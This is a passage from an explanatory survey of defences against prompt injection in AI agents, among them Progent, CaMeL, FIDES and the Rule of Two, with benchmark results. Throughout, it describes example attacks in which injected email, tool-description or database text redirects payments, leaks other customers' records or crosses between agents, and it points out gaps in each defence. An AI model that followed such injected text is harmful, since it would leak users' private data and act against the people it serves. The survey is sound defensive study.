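On AgentDojo, injected attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On a second benchmark, Progent reduced the rate to 3.9%, compared with 70.3% for an unprotected agent. The agents still completed about as many of their assigned tasks. They used GPT-4o, an old model that follows injected text much more readily than current ones. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

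The solver contributed little to the 1.0% rate, because Progent approved every expansion automatically in that test. The first policy alone had already reduced the rate to 2.5%. When people reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded, but these reviewers were looking for inappropriate rules. A busy developer who approves nearly every prompt would act more like automatic approval.

### An outside test

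An attack can fail even under a loose policy, because the model may ignore the injected text. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the policies more directly in *Ajar*. For AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, they generated 10,471 tests of whether a defence would allow a particular tool call, covering both necessary and unnecessary calls.

In one task, an agent has to read a landlord's notice and raise a standing rent payment to 1,200. An attacker wants it to use the same tool to redirect a different payment. A list of permitted tools can't distinguish these two uses, so a defence has to check the arguments in the tool call. Progent allowed the agent to set the correct rent, but also to set it to 0.01.

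Sharma and colleagues gave more weight to dangerous calls, counting an unnecessary but harmless read as 1 and an irreversible action that affected money or other people as 27. The results below are for defences that used Claude Sonnet 5 to make their decisions or write their policies.

| Defence | Unnecessary access allowed, weighted by harm | Necessary calls allowed | Tasks completed without and with the defence |
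|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant, a model that judges each call | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% and 74.2% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% and 87.6% |
| AC4A, one policy per task with no updates | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% and 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 92.4% and 89.0% |
| A perfect list of tool names, for comparison | 35.5% | 100% | Not measured |

The first three differ too little in unnecessary access to rank them. They differ much more in how much they hinder useful work. Progent and AC4A allowed about the same amount of unnecessary access, but the agent's task completion rate was 37 percentage points lower with AC4A. Progent's updates seem to reduce unnecessary access, which rose from 10.3% to 16.0% when Sharma and colleagues turned them off. Without the updates, Progent still allowed about as many necessary calls.

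Anthropic designed auto mode to block dangerous actions, not every unnecessary one, so its result counts against it less than it might seem. The test is also limited because AgentDojo's checks confirmed only 27% of the labels marking calls as necessary or unnecessary. Sharma and colleagues assigned the rest using their own rules.

Progent would have allowed the actions needed for 34 of the 609 injected attacks in this test (5.6%). This is compatible with its reported attack success rate of 1.0%, because an attack also requires the agent to follow the injected instructions. Part of the protection in such results therefore comes from the model's own resistance to injection.

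### Other ways to limit a task

Most online services let users grant access through OAuth, a standard in which a token covers broad kinds of action, such as sending payments. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a system called PAuth that authorises the exact operation a request implies, such as one payment of a given amount to a given person. In the paper's own tests, on AgentDojo and an OpenClaw installation, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. Real requests are often vaguer than test tasks, though, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that it can be unclear what a request covers.

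*TraceGrant* (2026) also tracks what the agent has already done. Each permission belongs to an unfinished part of the task, requires evidence for details such as the recipient, and can run out. Permission to send a customer one reply would not allow a second. *SkillScope* (2026) looks for excess access in skills by repeating a task with a suspicious action removed. If a skill for formatting invoices works just as well without reading the mailbox, the system blocks that action except in tasks that need it.

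Parkinson and colleagues would also charge the agent for access. It would start with a small set of permissions and a budget, and borrow more when needed. Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3, and the system multiplies the total by

*s* = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination already present. The combination in their example is outsiders' text, private data and a way to change or send things outside. With one of the three present, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three it would be infinite, so the system refuses the request outright.

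In one example, an agent that has read public bug reports spends 1.5 units a minute to read a public repository's code, and (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute to read and write it. Borrowing read and write access for 20 minutes would use 240 units. An agent that reads first, requests write access only after finding the problem, and returns both when finished would use 93. These figures come from a simulation with invented settings, and nobody has yet shown that models would try to save units. The budget would still limit an agent that ignored the rates, because the system takes back all borrowed access when the units run out.

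### When the job needs the dangerous permission

Suppose the dental software firm lets its assistant answer support emails as well as read them. The assistant must then read strangers' messages, look up private information and send text outside the firm. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs.

Rules can still block many attacks. The firm could allow one reply per email, only to the address the email came from, with no attachments. That would stop an attack like William Peltomäki's, in which injected text made an agent pass private emails to someone else. But an attacker could also write in as a customer and get the assistant to quote another clinic's invoices in its reply. The rules would allow this because the tool and the recipient are both permitted. Progent's rules can look for patterns in the text, such as a card number,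 but can't detect whether a sentence reveals another clinic's business.

It would be safer to let the assistant read only the records of the customer it is answering, because it can't reveal what it hasn't read. Software outside the model would have to identify the customer and select the records. This would work for most questions about invoices or passwords. A personal assistant would be harder to limit this way, because a sensible reply to one email may depend on any other message in the mailbox.

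The firm would have the same difficulty if a dentist wrote that her bookings had been mixed up with another clinic's. To answer her, the assistant would need to read both clinics' records and write to one set, and that access is all an attacker posing as the dentist would need.

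## Keeping untrusted text away from sensitive actions

Narrower permissions can't fully protect the dental software firm if its assistant answers support emails, because the assistant needs access to strangers' messages and private records, and a way to send text out. The firm could instead assume that a malicious email will sometimes mislead the model, and have ordinary software decide which actions a stranger's text may influence.

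### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", also named the "lethal trifecta". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists its parts as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent collect the private data and send it out. The theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

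AI companies had promptly fixed almost all the flaws of this kind that Willison collected, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But they can't do that for a user who combines tools from different sources, as MCP encourages people to do. Later writers often use Willison's term without naming him. For example, *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) introduces it only as a phrase that people sometimes use, before discussing OpenClaw.

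Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

| What the firm removes | What the assistant can still do | What the firm loses |
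|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Answer people the firm already trusts | Automatic replies to everyone else |
| Private data | Answer general questions about the product | Help with invoices and bookings |
| Sending | Read emails and records, and draft replies | Speed, because a person has to send each reply |

Only the last option suits a support mailbox, where strangers write about their own accounts. Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it could browse the internet first and gain access to internal systems only after the software has permanently cut off its outside communication.

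The trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's rule also covers damage, such as when an injected email makes an agent delete a repository. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed that addition and called the rule the best practical advice available. Willison then added an objection to the post: Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe, but this combination can do harm even without private data. If an agent could only read public bug reports and close them, one malicious report might make it close all the others.

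### Separate models for planning and reading

Both rules treat everything in a session alike once untrusted text has entered it. A more precise approach controls which model reads that text. In 2023, Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's outputs under names such as "summary 1", and the privileged model can use those names without receiving the outputs themselves.

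In a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described a gap in this pattern. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so anyone who can edit the notes may be able to make it return a different one. The privileged model would then send the document to the attacker, even though its plan was correct and it never read any malicious text.

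### How CaMeL handles a request

Debenedetti and colleagues closed the gap with CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan and tracks where each value came from (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

Suppose a developer at the firm asks the assistant to find yesterday's email from a dentist about her invoice and send her a copy.

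1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: find the email, extract the invoice number, fetch the invoice and send it to the email's sender.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it with its source and the people who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an invoice number. The interpreter tags the number as derived from the email.
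4. The interpreter fetches the invoice, which only the firm's staff and the clinic it belongs to may read.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the firm's policy, which says that an invoice may go only to someone allowed to read it. The dentist is allowed, so the interpreter sends it.

If the email also told the assistant to change the product's code, the program would contain no step for doing so. An attacker who posed as a customer might get the quarantined model to return another clinic's invoice number. The interpreter would fetch that invoice, find that the attacker wasn't one of its permitted readers, and block the outgoing email or ask a person. Rules that cover only tools and recipients would have let this attack through. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes an extension of CaMeL, states that an injection "can only alter the value bound to a variable".

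The division of work can also protect privacy. Extracting an invoice number is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the firm's own server. The company that hosts the privileged model would then receive the developer's request but not the customers' emails.

### How FIDES handles the same request

CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole plan before the agent reads anything. FIDES, a design from Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop in which a model chooses one action at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain that it attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. If R(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then the readers of anything derived from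 both *x* and *y* are

R(*x*) ∩ R(*y*)

The firm's staff may read the records of both clinic A and clinic B, but each clinic may read only its own. So only the staff may read an answer that draws on both clinics' records.

FIDES would handle the developer's request as follows.

1. The planning model requests the email. The software hides the untrusted text behind a variable name, but shows the model any details it labels as trusted, such as the date.
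2. The planning model asks a quarantined model to extract the invoice number. The software stores the answer in another variable without showing it to the planning model.
3. The planning model requests the invoice with that number, and the software fills in the hidden value. It then stores the invoice in a third variable.
4. When the planning model asks to send the invoice, the software makes two checks. The decision to send must come from a context that contains no untrusted text, and everyone who will receive the invoice must be allowed to read it.

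The designs differ more when the next step depends on what the email says. For example, the developer may want the assistant to send the invoice only if the dentist asked for a copy. CaMeL's privileged model can write this condition into its program, but it has to foresee each possibility. In FIDES, the planning model can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and read the answer. A malicious email could change a no to a yes, but a one-bit answer can't carry a new instruction, so a policy may reasonably accept it.

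The planning model in FIDES can also open the whole email. Its context then becomes untrusted, and the software blocks later actions that require a trusted context. Even if the email completely fooled the model, the model couldn't change the product's code.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the requirement that an agent's tool calls follow a plan determined only by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text may select a branch already in the plan but can't add one. The data policy limits which values each tool call may use. Unlike a filter that catches most attacks, control-flow integrity doesn't weaken as an attacker sends more emails.

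It depends on the labels and policies being right, the software enforcing them correctly, and the user, the tools and the tools' descriptions all being trustworthy. Invariant Labs' attack through a changed tool description would work against either design, because the planning model reads those descriptions. Neither design stops the bookkeeper from having the product's code changed, since by default the software treats her request as trusted too.

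Costa and colleagues prove that their method can enforce "explicit secrecy", which prevents the agent from passing protected data directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. But an outsider may still learn something from the agent's actions. If the assistant sent a notice only to clinics with unpaid bills, anyone who saw a clinic receive it would know that the clinic owed money. A stronger guarantee would prevent this, but under it, an agent that had read a secret could do almost nothing that outsiders could observe.

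CaMeL has no comparable proof, and its tracking had gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter updated labels only for the steps it ran, so a skipped step could reveal a secret. The interpreter also ran inside an ordinary retry loop with no tracking, which could let an attacker learn a secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents as an alternative and verified its security guarantees with the proof checker Lean. The proofs cover the program that actually calls the model, but they can't show that an owner has labelled the data correctly.

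### Results on AgentDojo and later tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. In the table below, the ordinary agent with checks enforces the same policies as FIDES but doesn't hide untrusted text from its model. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent must see some data before choosing its next step.

| Tasks completed, with no attack | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Tasks that depend on the data |
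|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks. But the comparison with no checks is more relevant to a company deciding whether to adopt any of these checks, and there the average over the four rows falls from 84% to 50%. Part of this drop was due to the model, which often confused variable names or called the wrong tool. With OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

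Injected text succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without checks, 21 times against FIDES with its checks off, and never against FIDES with them on. With its checks off, FIDES hides text but doesn't enforce a policy. A simple filter that removes unneeded tools did at least as well, letting through 20 attacks.

AgentDojo scored three attacks as successful against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspecting them. The cases they discounted across all the agents included actions that the software had blocked, messages that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed only the wording of a text. Discounting such cases is fair in a test of whether the policies held, but "no successful attacks" does not mean that injected text had no effect.

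The labels also helped, because Costa and colleagues knew in advance where the attacks would be. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. The dental software firm wouldn't know where to expect attacks, so it would have to either distrust more data and complete fewer tasks, or risk trusting a field that an attacker could write in.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that turning on its policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed. Their own agent, whose checks are always on, completed about as many as CaMeL did without checks. Two of 1,296 attacks on their agent succeeded.

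A newer design tries to avoid restricting an agent after it has read untrusted text. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads such text in a temporary branch of the conversation, then discards the branch and keeps only an answer in a fixed format, so the main conversation remains trusted. APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If those runs were independent, the true success rate for the same attacks could still be about 0.2%.

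These designs also take money and time. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports the cost of 17 tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen, with up to five attempts at each.

| | Text read by models, in tokens | Text written by models, in tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.8 million | 13,000 | Not counted, as the model ran locally |
| CaMeL | 3.0 million | 456,000 | $5.40 |
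| FIDES | 51.7 million | 1.9 million | $76.07 |

That is about 32 cents per task for CaMeL and $4.47 for FIDES. CaMeL is cheaper partly because it plans once, whereas FIDES returns to the planning model after every action. Operating a screen takes many small actions, so the cost difference would probably be smaller for a short job such as sending an invoice. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower on AgentDojo than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

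### When one agent gives orders to another

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a coordinating agent that got job applicants' details from one agent and told another to post a summary in Slack. All three agents used CaMeL. The coordinator's software tagged the summary as untrusted, but the coordinator included it in its instructions to the Slack agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. Injected text in the applicant database could therefore make the Slack agent email the details to an outsider.

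OpenClaw had a similar fault when it stored messages from other agent sessions as though a person had typed them. Peters-Gill and colleagues address this kind of fault by sending instructions and data between agents separately and keeping the tags attached to the data. They call this multi-CaMeL and tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate is reassuring about the benchmark's attacks, but less so about an attacker who knows that messages between agents are the weak point.

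### False summaries, open-ended requests and policies

If a developer asks for a summary of the morning's support emails, both designs let a quarantined model write it. One of those emails could contain an instruction to leave out another customer's complaint or return an empty summary. No tool call would break a policy, and the developer might never learn of the complaint. FIDES can require that everything in an outgoing message be trusted, but it then could not send any summary of strangers' emails.

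The guarantee also covers only who influenced an action, not whether the action was sensible. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES's planning model treated a large transaction as suspicious and changed the password without reading the transaction's description. This broke no rule because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

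Open-ended requests are harder. If the developer tells the assistant to deal with the morning's emails, the right actions depend on what the emails say, so CaMeL can't write a complete plan before reading them. FIDES can offer the quarantined model a fixed list of choices, such as sending an invoice or resetting a password, but a customer with an unusual problem won't fit the list. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocked them as intended, since an attacker also wants the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file.

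Eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations explicitly accept this trade. Their paper, which Willison (2025) describes in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

The firm would also have to write the policies and keep them up to date, with a rule for every tool that sends or changes something and a correct list of readers for every customer record. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but noted that people may have shared it more widely. Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage such rules, and admits he has trouble with cloud permissions himself after two decades in application security.

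Even correct labels will sometimes block legitimate work. For example, a full answer to the dentist with the mixed-up bookings may draw on both clinics' records. FIDES would then let only the staff read it, so a person would have to check the reply and send it.

### Whether the designs cost too much usefulness

Assistants built this way may fail at too many tasks for most people to use them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, accept that such defences have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. But they argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it gives the protected agent no human help, while it lets the unprotected agent take every sensitive action without asking. Many products require a person to approve such actions, so a fair test would also count the approvals.

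Kolluri and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without human approval. They also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planning model has access to the policies and searches for actions that comply with them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA. When people could approve actions, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across all tasks and FIDES needed about 19.

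On WASP, a test in which agents use simulated copies of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab, injected text diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and the model. It never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. But the only tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, so the agent never had to read a stranger's text to decide what to do.

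The argument works well against products that ask a person to approve every sensitive action. It is weaker against Claude Code's auto mode or Codex's automatic review, which already avoid most of those requests. Those products offer no guarantee, but their users may not notice the lack of one until an attack succeeds.

PRUDENTIA can replace some separate approvals with one broader approval. If an email lists ten jobs, the agent can ask the user to vouch for the whole email once instead of approving each action. But if the user overlooks a malicious line, the software will trust that line too. Kolluri and colleagues' results assume that people would stop any harmful action they were asked about, which volunteers in permission-prompt studies often failed to do.

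Better models should reduce the loss of usefulness. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models and found that multi-CaMeL's effect on usefulness tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest. Most of the other figures come from GPT-4o, o1 and similar models, which are now far behind the best, so a current system would probably lose less than a third of tasks. A stronger model will make fewer mistakes with variables, but it still can't base its plan on an email it hasn't read.

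A company can also apply the principle without tracking every value. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to prevent untrusted text from authorising consequential actions on its own. In its example, a coding agent finds instructions in a repository to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, and the agent may propose a fix but not merge it.

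The dental software firm could use a full design for requests whose steps it knows in advance, such as sending a customer her own invoice. For everything else, the assistant could read the email and draft a reply, but could not send it or change the product.
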